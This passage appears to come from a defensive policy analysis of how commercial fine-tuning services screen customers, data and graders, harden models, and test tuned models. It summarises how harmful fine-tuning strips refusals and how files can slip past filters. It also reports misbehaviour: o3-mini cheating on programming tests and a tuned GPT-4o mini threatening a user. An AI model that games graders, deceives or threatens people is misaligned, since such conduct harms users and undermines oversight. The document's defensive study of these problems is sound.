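A provider could also argue that its model adds little risk because open models can already do the same things. Wallace's group gave this comparison extra weight because OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after publishing it. But the comparison does not show that a model is safe because, as the group warned, a series of releases could each add little risk and still reach a dangerous level together.

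### Published tests of tunable models

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes part of this procedure for o4-mini, a closed model that customers can fine-tune. OpenAI tested helpful-only versions of both models and the planned release versions. On long questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category. The release versions refused every question about operational planning, so a reader who saw only those refusals would have badly underestimated what both models could do.

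OpenAI concluded that neither model reached High, though it thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On the test of errors in published protocols, every version of o4-mini scored below the median expert's 42%. These results support the argument that the models would stay below High if a customer only removed their refusals. They are weaker evidence about a customer who adds specialist skills, because the card's only example of custom training is removing refusals.

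While preparing the gpt-oss study, OpenAI later trained a malicious version of o4-mini and gave METR preliminary results and transcripts from the tests. A fine-tuning service needs this kind of test, and o4-mini was a model that OpenAI's customers could tune. But OpenAI did the testing to prepare for releasing an open model, and the published study includes only a limited comparison between gpt-oss and an o4-mini trained not to refuse.

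Anthropic ran its Claude 3 fine-tuning test on Opus, the largest model in the family, while the model that customers can tune on Amazon's cloud is Claude 3 Haiku. If Opus was too weak to be dangerous, Haiku very probably was too. However, the result for Opus is less certain because the test used imperfect training answers, which Greenblatt's group criticised.

Amazon states in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it uses "maximal capability assessments" to compare its Nova models with its critical thresholds. That phrase could mean anything from careful prompting to full specialist training, and the difference matters a great deal for models that customers can retrain.

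## Screening customers and their training data

Before training starts, a provider can check who the customer is, bind the customer to terms of use and examine the training file. None of these safeguards is enough alone, because a reputable customer can upload a damaging file by accident and a malicious one can upload a file that looks harmless.

### Checking the customer

Microsoft applies no special check to most customers. Anyone with an account on Azure, its cloud platform, can use the models sold there, except those Microsoft has designated "Limited Access". For those models, customers must register and meet Microsoft's criteria. They also need approval to switch off Microsoft's abuse monitoring or the runtime filters, which check requests and answers while a model is in use. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for that approval.

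Hosts have also used sales approval to limit early access. AliciaFrame (2024), in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, reported that Microsoft tried GPT-4 fine-tuning with a group of early customers for six months before opening it to the public. When Anthropic introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, customers had to request access through their Amazon account team or a support ticket. A preview gives the host time to learn how people use the service, but this protection ends when the service opens to everyone.

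OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning also screens customers, though OpenAI did not present it that way. Someone with bad intentions can no longer open a new account and start a fine-tuning job. Active customers, and anyone who takes over their accounts, face no new obstacle until January 2027.

Terms of use give the host grounds to cancel a job or suspend an account, though they cannot stop a dishonest customer. They can also extend a provider's rules to another company's service. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that "automated tests" have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. The page advises the customer to remove anything that conflicts with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists.

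### Automated review of files

Microsoft gives the fullest account of how it reviews training data. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft automatically checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, and grades such content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If the file contains harmful content above a set level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and charges nothing. Microsoft does not disclose the level, and customers cannot change it.

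Fraud, malware and wrong medical advice do not fit naturally into any of the four categories. Microsoft wrote that description for models of the GPT-4 and GPT-4o generation, so it may have added categories since.

When OpenAI launched the service, it screened training data with its Moderation API and a second moderation system powered by GPT-4, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* (2023). The Moderation API is a free public tool that gives each text an overall verdict, plus a verdict and a score for each category of harm.

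More recently, OpenAI described automated screening of training and test files that begins when the customer starts a job rather than when they upload the files. A customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. A host that allows such reuse should screen old files again whenever it improves its filter.

When OpenAI rejects a training file, it tells the customer that the file either contains "too many examples" that violate the usage policies or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The first reason suggests that OpenAI tolerates some violations, though the company does not disclose how many. The second suggests that OpenAI also considers what the examples would teach the model.

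Amazon's error message for Claude fine-tuning jobs gives no categories or thresholds. Google Cloud describes automated classifiers that look for abuse, and it may log a customer's prompts when the classifiers detect something suspicious. That description concerns models in use, so it is unclear whether Google also screens tuning files and, if so, by what standard.

### Complaints about false rejections

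Customers on OpenAI's developer forum complain that the screening blocks harmless files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that OpenAI rejected a file even though the public moderation tool had found nothing wrong with the training examples. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reported that the same file passed for GPT-3.5 but failed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare worker complained that the screening flagged names and search results.

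These posts show that some customers are frustrated, but not how often OpenAI rejects clean files, because outsiders cannot inspect the files and customers whose files pass have little reason to post. Some of the complaints also have innocent explanations. If OpenAI still uses a second system, a file can pass the public tool and fail the full check. A stricter filter for newer models may be deliberate, since a more capable model can do more harm if fine-tuning removes its refusals.

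Some honest customers need harmful material in their training files. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after a job failed with the message "violence (70)". Ayala's organisation was training a classifier and needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the runtime filters, but that approval did not cover the check on training data. Anthropic's demonstration of Haiku fine-tuning needed similar material, because it taught the model to recognise insults, threats and explicit content in forum comments.

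AWS acknowledges that its safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Its examples of legitimate need include police analysts who review threats and healthcare providers who process notes about patients in crisis. A training-data filter could avoid some of these errors by judging each answer together with its request. It could accept a threatening message paired with the label "threat", which teaches the model to classify threats, and still reject an example in which the model's answer is itself a threat.

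### The arithmetic of tolerance

Even a very accurate filter will reject many clean files if one flag is enough to fail a file. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a clean example with probability p, and its errors are independent. For a clean file of n examples,

P(rejected) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 1,000, a clean file of 1,000 examples has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of being rejected. The phone company with fifty call summaries would face about a 5% chance, while a customer with 10,000 clean examples would almost always have the file rejected. To reject only 1% of clean 1,000-example files, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 clean examples.

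The host can instead accept a file with a few flags. The table compares four limits on the number of flags for files of 1,000 examples. The last column is for a file with ten openly harmful examples, the number that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi's experiment. It assumes that the filter has a 90% chance of recognising each one.

| Flags tolerated | Clean files rejected | Files with ten harmful examples accepted |
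|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | Under 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| 10 | Almost none | 66% |

A limit of three to five flags works far better here than zero tolerance and still stops nearly all the harmful files. But it lets through some files with fewer harmful examples. With a limit of three, a file containing three harmful examples would pass almost half the time. The results also depend on how many harmful examples the filter catches. If it caught only half, a limit of five would let through 40% of the files that contain ten harmful examples.

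The limit also has to suit the size of the file. A rule that allowed flags on 1% of examples would accept 500 flagged examples in a file of 50,000 examples, the largest size that OpenAI and Microsoft have accepted for reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). But a fixed limit of three would reject practically every clean file of that size, because the filter would wrongly flag about 50 examples in each. A limit of about 67 would reject roughly 1% of these clean files. It would also allow more harmful examples than the limit for a small file does, which is a reason to cap file sizes.

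Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A filter that flags discussion of violence as encouragement of it will make the same mistake throughout a police force's file. If it wrongly flagged 5% of a 1,000-example file, it would produce about 50 flags, and none of the limits in the table would help. The host could set a higher limit for customers whose work it has verified, but it would then depend more on having verified them properly.

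### Reviewing the dataset as a whole

A dataset can be harmful as a whole even when no single example is, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes that researchers have shown such datasets can pass screening. Changing how many flagged examples a provider allows does not solve this, because each example is still judged separately.

A reviewer of the whole dataset would check whether the examples fit the purpose the customer gave, how many of the answers are wrong, and how far the answers differ from what the original model would have written. That difference seemed to cause most of the accidental damage in Fraser's experiments. When a customer tunes a model several times, the reviewer should consider all the files together, since the final model reflects all of them.

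A language model could do much of this reading, but not always in a single pass. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain half a million tokens, and Microsoft's largest permitted file holds roughly 128 million. The reviewer would have to read large files in parts or take a sample.

Reading a random sample of a file is a good way to find common faults, but it often misses rare ones. In Wang's experiments, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 25% of its health examples were wrong. A random sample of 20 examples from such a file would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.75²⁰), though it may take a reader with medical knowledge to recognise a subtle error. If only ten examples in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 20 would include at least one just 18% of the time, and the reviewer would need to read about 260 of the 1,000 for a 95% chance. A host therefore needs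 to check every example automatically as well as read a sample closely.

Neither kind of review can do much when training on ordinary, harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned developers don't know about this risk, so the host has to change the training or test the result. Some researchers have built auditing agents, AI systems that examine the trained model as well as the data.

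### Human review and privacy

A person can ask a customer what a strange file is for, but only if automated checks first narrow down the files. Suppose a host receives 100,000 files of 1,000 examples each, and 100 of the files are malicious. With a limit of three flags, the filter would reject about 1,900 clean files and, at best, all 100 malicious ones. About 95% of the rejected files would be clean, which is a good reason to have someone look at them before accusing a customer. Reading 2,000 files is a lot of work but feasible, whereas under zero tolerance the reviewers would have about 63,000 to read.

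Screening training data reduces privacy. Training files may contain patients' records, legal documents or private phone calls, and a customer may have promised never to show them to outsiders. Hosts compete partly on confidentiality. Microsoft promises that customers' training data is not available to OpenAI, and it does not store the data as part of its safety evaluations. Not storing it protects customers but may make it harder to connect a rejected file with similar files that arrive later.

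Microsoft already has detailed rules for human review of prompts sent to deployed models and the models' answers. Reviewers can read only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that is part of a potentially abusive pattern. They work from secure computers, and team managers must approve each request for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there. Some customers can get approval to opt out of human review. If automated review then finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask them to accept human review to reduce the risk of losing access to the service.

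These rules do not describe review of training files. But for previews of generative AI features, Microsoft's terms let authorised employees review customer data that has triggered the company's automated systems, unless the product's documentation rules this out. That wording seems broad enough to include a training file.

The rules for prompts would also suit training files. If a customer's file fails screening, the host could let the customer choose between withdrawing it and letting a named reviewer read the flagged examples. Most honest customers would never face this choice, so they would lose no privacy. Hospitals and law firms might still have to refuse the review, and for them the host would need a reviewer inside the customer's organisation or an automated second check.

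### Screening the graders customers write

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* describes automated screening of the training and test files, as OpenAI's guide does. Screening only these files leaves out the grader, which determines much of what the model learns.

Microsoft's Validate Grader function checks that a grader is configured correctly before the job runs, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists a similar command. A correctly configured grader can still reward flattery or dangerous advice. It is unclear whether either company also checks what a grader rewards.

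Checking the grader for harmful words would not reveal much. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security. Half of its score depends on whether it correctly answers "yes", "no" or "needs review". GPT-4o awards the other half, using instructions that contain the company's security policy and a scale from 0 for completely incorrect explanations to 1 for fully correct ones. Reversing that scale would change almost none of the words, but the training would then reward incorrect explanations. Python graders, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in 2025, may contain no revealing words.

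A more promising approach is to test whether the grader scores good answers above bad ones. Microsoft already lets customers run a grader on sample answers to see the scores. A host could use the same function on pairs of answers to the customer's own questions, one good and one harmful or wrong. If the grader scored the worse answer higher in 40 of 50 pairs, the host would have a strong reason to stop the job. A language model would probably have to write the pairs, since general test answers would reveal little about a grader built for, say, contract law.

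The host can also screen the answers that earn high scores during training. These are in effect the training examples, and the host's own machines produce them. The host can screen them even when the grader runs on the customer's systems, as Google and Amazon allow, because it still receives the scores. It has to keep screening throughout the job, since answers that are rare at the start can become common once the grader has rewarded them.

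Checking high-scoring answers would help honest customers too. OpenAI's guide warns that a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the grader and score well without being correct, as o3-mini did when it learned to cheat on programming tests. The guide recommends reading the model's answers before using the model, and watching for large changes in how much it reasons before it answers. A host that monitored these signals could pause the job and warn the customer while the grader was still easy to fix.

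## Changing the training process so that safety behaviour survives

Because a host runs the training, it can protect refusals without recognising every harmful file. It can harden the model before customers use it, change a customer's job while it runs, or repair the fine-tuned model afterwards. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences into the same stages. For open models, hardening is the only option, because changing a job or repairing its result requires control over the training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that mainly commercial hosts have this control.

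To test these methods, researchers usually take a small open model, mix harmful requests and compliant answers into an ordinary training file, and fine-tune the model with and without the defence. They then give each version new harmful requests, and the harmful score is the share of its answers that a moderation model flags. They also measure task accuracy to see whether the model still learns the task the customer wants it for.

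### Hardening the model beforehand

A provider has to harden its model without knowing how much of a future customer's file will be harmful, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) emphasises. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, try to make harmful examples teach the model less, whatever their number. Training follows the slope of the loss, so an example has little influence where the loss is nearly flat. Antibody measures steepness as

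S(θ) = L(θ) − min L(φ), over all φ within a distance ρ of θ

where θ stands for the model's weights and L is the loss on the provider's own collection of harmful requests with compliant answers. S is the most that a small change to the weights could reduce that loss.

In each hardening step, the provider simulates harmful fine-tuning by moving a copy of the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers L fastest, and measures how far L falls. It then updates the real weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and L falls less in the simulation. It also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated move.

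Flattening the loss helps, but not enough on its own. When 20% of the examples in the customer's file were harmful, it cut Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Such protection can also weaken as the file grows. With Booster, an earlier method that uses almost the same calculation, the harmful score in Nguyen's tests was 1.6% after training on 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500.

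Other tests of hardening are mostly discouraging. Hossain's group applied seven methods to three open models of about 8 billion weights, and none reliably withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model's abilities. *INSEP* (2026) reports that, with every defence it tried, a small Llama model's harm score after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning was within 0.07 of the undefended model's. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that six methods usually delayed the loss of refusals rather than preventing it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) re-examined two leading defences for open models and found that both fail against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

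Kuo's result applies much less to a hosted service because, as the group notes, someone who holds the weights can combine and search through attacks in ways that are not possible against a model behind a provider's interface. Zloczower's result is more relevant, but a provider can limit how long customers train a hosted model, which it cannot do for a model they have downloaded.

Such a limit can make hardening useful. Hossain's group capped training at 64 steps and harmful data at 2%, then tuned Booster against that weaker attack. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 instead of 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale of how much answers help with harmful requests, but Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. The cap is also very tight, since even the phone company's small job could take 150 steps.

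Hardening can make the model worse for every customer, including those who pose no risk. Two of the seven methods cut the Llama models' accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions from around 40% to under 10%. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 8 percentage points even after tuning. A host could limit the damage by using the hardened model only for fine-tuning and serving the original to everyone else.

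### Changing the customer's job

The simplest change is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's file. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Jailbreak to Protect*. After training on harmless school mathematics, the harmful score was 7.9% with the safety examples and 33.0% without them, and accuracy hardly changed. Safety examples therefore look like a good remedy for accidental damage, but they did little against a heavily contaminated file. When half the customer's examples were harmful, the score reached 66.3% even with safety examples.

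A host can also add a training penalty for moving the model too far from the original. One such method, LDIFS, limits changes in the model's activations. It held Llama's harmful score at about 17% regardless of the share of harmful data. On Qwen3-4B it barely lowered the score, to 71.0% from 72.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. A provider would have to test such a limit on its own model before relying on it.

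Antibody instead changes how much each example counts. For every example in a batch, it compares the probability the model gives the customer's answer with the probability it gives a standard refusal:

q = P(customer's answer) / P(refusal)

weight = q / (sum of q over the batch)

Suppose the model assigns a call summary 100 times the probability of a refusal, and a harmful answer a hundredth of it. The summary then counts 10,000 times as much as the harmful answer in that training step. The host recalculates the weights at every step, so they adjust as the model learns the customer's task. Adding this weighting to the flattened model lowered the harmful score from 13.0% to 4.4%, and training the model beforehand to keep refusing after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2%.

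Antibody's weights in a batch always add up to one, so the method can only favour some examples over others. It has no effect on a batch of one example, and it cannot protect a model from a file in which nearly everything is harmful. Nguyen's main tests went no higher than 25% harmful data. A host would have to choose the batch size itself and still screen files. The weighting may also hinder an honest customer who trains a moderation model, if the original model tends to refuse that customer's requests.

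Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use a signal from inside the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Heads often direct much of their attention to one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Surgery measures the sink's share of attention in each head, once for harmful answers and once for refusals of the same kinds of request. The difference for head h is

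d(h) = sink attention on harmful answers − sink attention on refusals

As the share of harmful training data rose, more heads had a positive difference. Surgery therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = loss on customer's data + λ × average of max(0, d(h))

At each step the host draws one batch each of the customer's data, harmful answers and refusals. It uses the harmful answers and refusals to calculate the difference d(h) for each head, then updates the weights to reduce the total loss. Only heads with a positive d(h) add to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. After training, d(h) had moved towards negative values for more than 96% of the heads.

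The explanation is less certain than the scores. In one of the group's tests, the number of positive heads rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share went from zero to half. The paper also gives two contradictory descriptions of its experiment on switching heads off, so it is hard to tell whether these heads cause the harmful behaviour.

The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful data made up 20% of the customer's file in the Antibody tests and 10% in the Surgery tests.

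| Method | Model | Customer's task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, defended | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | Open-ended instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| Antibody | Qwen-2-7B | School mathematics | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
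| Antibody | Gemma-2-9B | Judging film reviews | 40.8% | 11.3% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B | Sorting news by topic | 31.0% | 7.4% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| Surgery | Gemma-2-9B | School mathematics | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Surgery | Qwen2.5-14B | School mathematics | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

For open-ended instructions, "accuracy" is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. That task is the closest to general assistant work, and Antibody protected least on it and somewhat reduced performance. On most of the narrow tasks, the defended models did as well as the ordinary ones or better. This may be because harmful examples interfere with learning the task, but that would not explain why Antibody also raised mathematics accuracy from 12.2% to 15.8% on a file with no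 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning may have performed below its best in that comparison.

Both methods depend on the learning rate. At ten times their usual rates, Antibody's harmful score rose sharply and Surgery's reached 23.3%. Surgery's mathematics accuracy also fell to 6.2%, though ordinary fine-tuning did almost as badly. At a tenth of the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score was only 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. A host that lets customers set the learning rate would weaken the defence.

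The extra computing cost is moderate. In the groups' own tests, Antibody lengthened each job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours and needed a one-time hardening stage of almost six hours beforehand. Surgery lengthened each job from 0.19 to 0.24 hours. If prices rose in proportion, Antibody would add about $7,400 and Surgery about $2,500 to the $9,600 job on Microsoft's largest file, while the phone company's bill would rise by a dollar or two.

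### Repairing the fine-tuned model

The host can repair a model after any fine-tuning job, whatever settings the customer chose. Antidote, for example, removes weights that it identifies as harmful, and SafeLoRA moves the customer's adapter towards changes that it treats as safe. However, it is hard to separate the damage from what the customer wanted the model to learn.

Ham's group deals with this by combining repair with a change to the job. Their method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, works as follows:

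1. Before opening the service, the provider trains a "buffer" adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests.
2. It trains a repair adapter that makes the model refuse again even with the buffer attached. This training includes harmless requests, because otherwise the model learns to refuse everything.
3. During the customer's job, the host attaches the buffer, keeps it fixed and trains only the customer's adapter. The model already gives harmful answers, so harmful examples have little left to teach it.
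4. The host removes the buffer and merges the repair adapter with the customer's.

The merging formula is

final weights = W + ½(U + R − αQQᵀR)

Here W is the original weights, U the customer's adapter and R the repair adapter. Q describes the directions in which U changes the model's output, so QQᵀR is the part of the repair that acts in those directions. α sets how much of that part is subtracted, which keeps the repair from disturbing the customer's task.

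The table gives average harmful scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on 1,000 examples, with different shares of harmful data. The last column shows mathematics accuracy with 10% harmful data.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0% | 75.2% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 41.6% | 73.3% |
| Antidote | 22.2% | 27.2% | 49.8% | 75.0% |
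| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 76.6% |

Antidote's scores at 50% varied by about 20 points between runs, so a host would find it hard to promise anything about a particular customer's model. The last method depends heavily on the buffer. When Ham's group left it out, the same repair gave a harmful score of 21.8% and an accuracy of 56.6%, because harmful changes had become part of the customer's adapter and the merging step protected them too.

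Buffer-and-Reinforce adds almost no time to each job, but the buffer is itself a ready-made way to remove refusals. Ham's group recommends keeping the buffer under strict control. A host that deploys intermediate versions during training, as Google does, would also have to remove the buffer from each version and repair that version before deploying it.

### How far the results carry over

These scores depend heavily on the experimental setup. Ham's and Liu's groups both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics examples with 10% harmful data, but ordinary fine-tuning produced a harmful score of 75.2% in one study and 27.6% in the other. The two groups also got opposite results for Lisa, a defence that alternates between safety examples and the customer's data. Lisa cut Gemma-2-9B's score from 59.1% to 7.7% in Ham's test, but in Liu's the score was higher with Lisa (32.2%) than without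 it (27.3%).

The choice of harmful data may also favour the defences. Nguyen's group found that portions of a commonly used collection overlap, so a defence may train on examples that later appear in the attack or the test. They built separate sets to avoid this. Liu's group took both the provider's and the customer's harmful examples from that collection, although Surgery also did well on two other sets of test questions. Ham's group used different sources for the provider and the customer, which is a fairer test. All three groups mainly used openly harmful examples, many of which a host's filter would probably catch. The methods would be most valuable against harmful data that passes the filter, but there is less evidence that they work on such data.

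None of the main tests used a model with more than 14 billion weights. Ham's group lacked the computing budget and access to test the largest models, and warned that the buffer may work less well on models that are harder to make compliant. Antibody covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its developers leave preference training and reinforcement fine-tuning to future work. A low harmful score is also weak evidence that a model is free of emergent misalignment, which needs its own remedies and tests.

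### Commercial use

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon is known to have said that it uses Antibody, Surgery or a similar defence in its commercial service. It is unclear whether Google or Microsoft uses one.

Amazon comes closest, by offering optional training data for its Nova models that customers can mix with their own. AWS lists "responsible AI" among the data categories, along with subjects such as mathematics and planning. But customers choose both the categories and the proportions, according to AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, which suggests 50–70% customer data for most uses and 80–90% for a well-defined task with plenty of examples. A customer who wanted to remove refusals could leave out the safety data.

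OpenAI told a researcher that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o used only the customer's data, with no added examples or hidden instructions. If the same was true of GPT-4o mini, the protection that Fraser's group noticed in that model probably did not come from added safety examples.

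## Testing each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it

Besides controlling the data and the training, a host can test the finished model and withhold it if too many of its answers are harmful. OpenAI and Microsoft describe a compulsory test of this kind. Google and Amazon describe evaluations that customers can run, but no safety test that a fine-tuned model has to pass.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's tests

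When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model's answers in 13 categories. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if it misses any of them.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Advice | Guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology, where that breaks the policies |
| Sensitive | Sensitive data that breaks the policies |
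| Highly sensitive | Highly sensitive data that breaks the policies |
| Illicit | Instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury |
| Threatening harassment | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
| Hate | Hatred based on a characteristic such as race, religion or disability |
| Threatening hate | Hatred that includes violence or serious harm towards the group |
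| Self-harm instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or directions for it |
| Self-harm intent | Statements by a speaker who is self-harming or plans to |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services |
| Sexual, minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 |

OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts. Four of the definitions amount to whatever breaks OpenAI's policies, so a customer can't tell from them what kind of advice, for example, would fail. If OpenAI blocks a model, it tells the customer which categories failed and suggests adding training examples on those subjects. It also advises customers to run their own tests. OpenAI has scheduled its evaluation tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and now refers customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

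The test is fairly quick. In a job log that Fraser and colleagues published from their work on GPT-4o mini, training took 42 minutes and the safety evaluation took 13 minutes. The log also lists two earlier versions of the model, saved before the evaluation began. The researchers could use those versions, but it is unclear whether OpenAI tested them.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model, as it does when it tests original models. It looks for the same four kinds of content as when it checks training data: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the rate of harmful answers is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and a customer's own filter settings don't affect them.

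Microsoft stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". That protects the customer's privacy, but two models that pass have the same record even if one gave harmful answers several times as often as the other. If Microsoft has only the verdicts, it can't notice the rate of harmful answers gradually rising over a series of fine-tuning jobs.

Microsoft also tests the model from a paused job before the customer can use it. At first, customers could pause jobs only for reasoning models, but Microsoft has announced that it extended pausing to other models (Muralidharan, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*). When a job runs to the end, Microsoft does not specify whether it tests all three versions the customer can deploy. In Fraser's experiments on open models, average harmfulness rose or stayed level with further passes over the data. The last version would therefore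 usually be the most harmful of the three, but a host shouldn't rely on that.

### Google and Amazon

Google Cloud lets customers add an automatic evaluation to a tuning job and choose what it measures. Google's sample code measures fluency. The feature is still in preview, and Google Cloud charges for the answers it generates. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends other tests that customers must also arrange themselves, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

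Amazon tests its original models extensively. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) describes work by outside firms that specialise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AWS warns that parts of this account don't apply to versions customers adapt through SageMaker AI, but it doesn't specify which. AWS's *Responsible use*, written for the first generation of Nova models, calls safety a shared responsibility and tells customers to evaluate outputs, especially those end users will see directly. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks for models made with Nova Forge, but these run only once the model is in use.

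Google or Amazon may test fine-tuned models without documenting it, but outsiders can't count on that and should assume that both leave testing to the customer. This is sensible for accuracy, since the customer knows the task best, but it works badly for safety, because a malicious customer won't report a dangerous result and an honest customer may not think to look for one.

### What the categories leave out

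OpenAI and Microsoft test whether a model's answers contain prohibited content, but these tests don't measure how much expert help the model could give. OpenAI's "illicit" category probably covers a plain request for weapon instructions. A model that refused such requests would pass, even if the customer's data had made it much better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The host has to test for that danger before the service opens. It could also briefly test the abilities of any model whose training data concerns biology or hacking.

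Neither list includes deception, flattery, cheating on tests or writing insecure code. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a model can acquire such habits and still refuse most harmful requests.

Tests can also leave gaps in language coverage. AWS states that Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but that it intends the model's guardrails for only 15. A host that tests only in English learns little about a model that a customer has tuned for another language.

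A model can also meet a pass threshold and still, on rare occasions, give a very bad answer. Fraser's group fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini on harmless data. These versions passed OpenAI's evaluation and were safer on average than the original, but one of them threatened to kill the user for voting in an election. The group saw nothing like that from the original model.

### How much safety scores vary

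Fraser's group studied how far a single safety score can be trusted. In June 2025 they reported on 150 fine-tuned versions of their two open models, saved after each of five passes over the data. They used another language model as the judge.

The random seed alone could change the score by up to nine percentage points. Repeating the test on the same model also changed the score, usually more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama model produced a reprimand on one attempt and the abuse on another.

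Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, had a less consistent effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but results for different seeds overlapped so much that researchers who trained only one model might have found the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. Customers can usually change the temperature after the host's test, so the host should test at several settings, including the highest it allows.

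The variation affects paying customers too. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a fine-tuning job had passed the safety check earlier, then failed with the same data, seed and settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. That suggests a fault in OpenAI's system rather than chance, though one complaint isn't enough to be sure.

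### Setting a pass threshold

Even if a model's true failure rate never changed, a test with a limited number of prompts would sometimes give the wrong verdict. Suppose a host uses 200 prompts in one category and blocks any model with more than ten failures. A model that fails 8% of the time will average 16 failures, but it can have a lucky run. Its chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum over k from 0 to 10 of C(200, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.07

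where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers fail. About 7% of such models would therefore pass. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates, and for a test with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 50 failures.

| True failure rate | Passes with 200 prompts | Passes with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 58% | 54% |
| 8% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
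| 10% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

The longer test almost eliminates mistakes about models that are well above or below the 5% limit, but the result for a model right at the limit is still close to a coin toss. The test can also use far more tokens than a small training job. Testing 13 categories requires 13,000 answers, and at 100 tokens each the model would produce 1.3 million tokens, compared with the 75,000 processed in the phone company's entire training job.

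Testing many categories increases the number of acceptable models that the host blocks by mistake. If such a model has a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent categories, then

P(blocked) = 1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12

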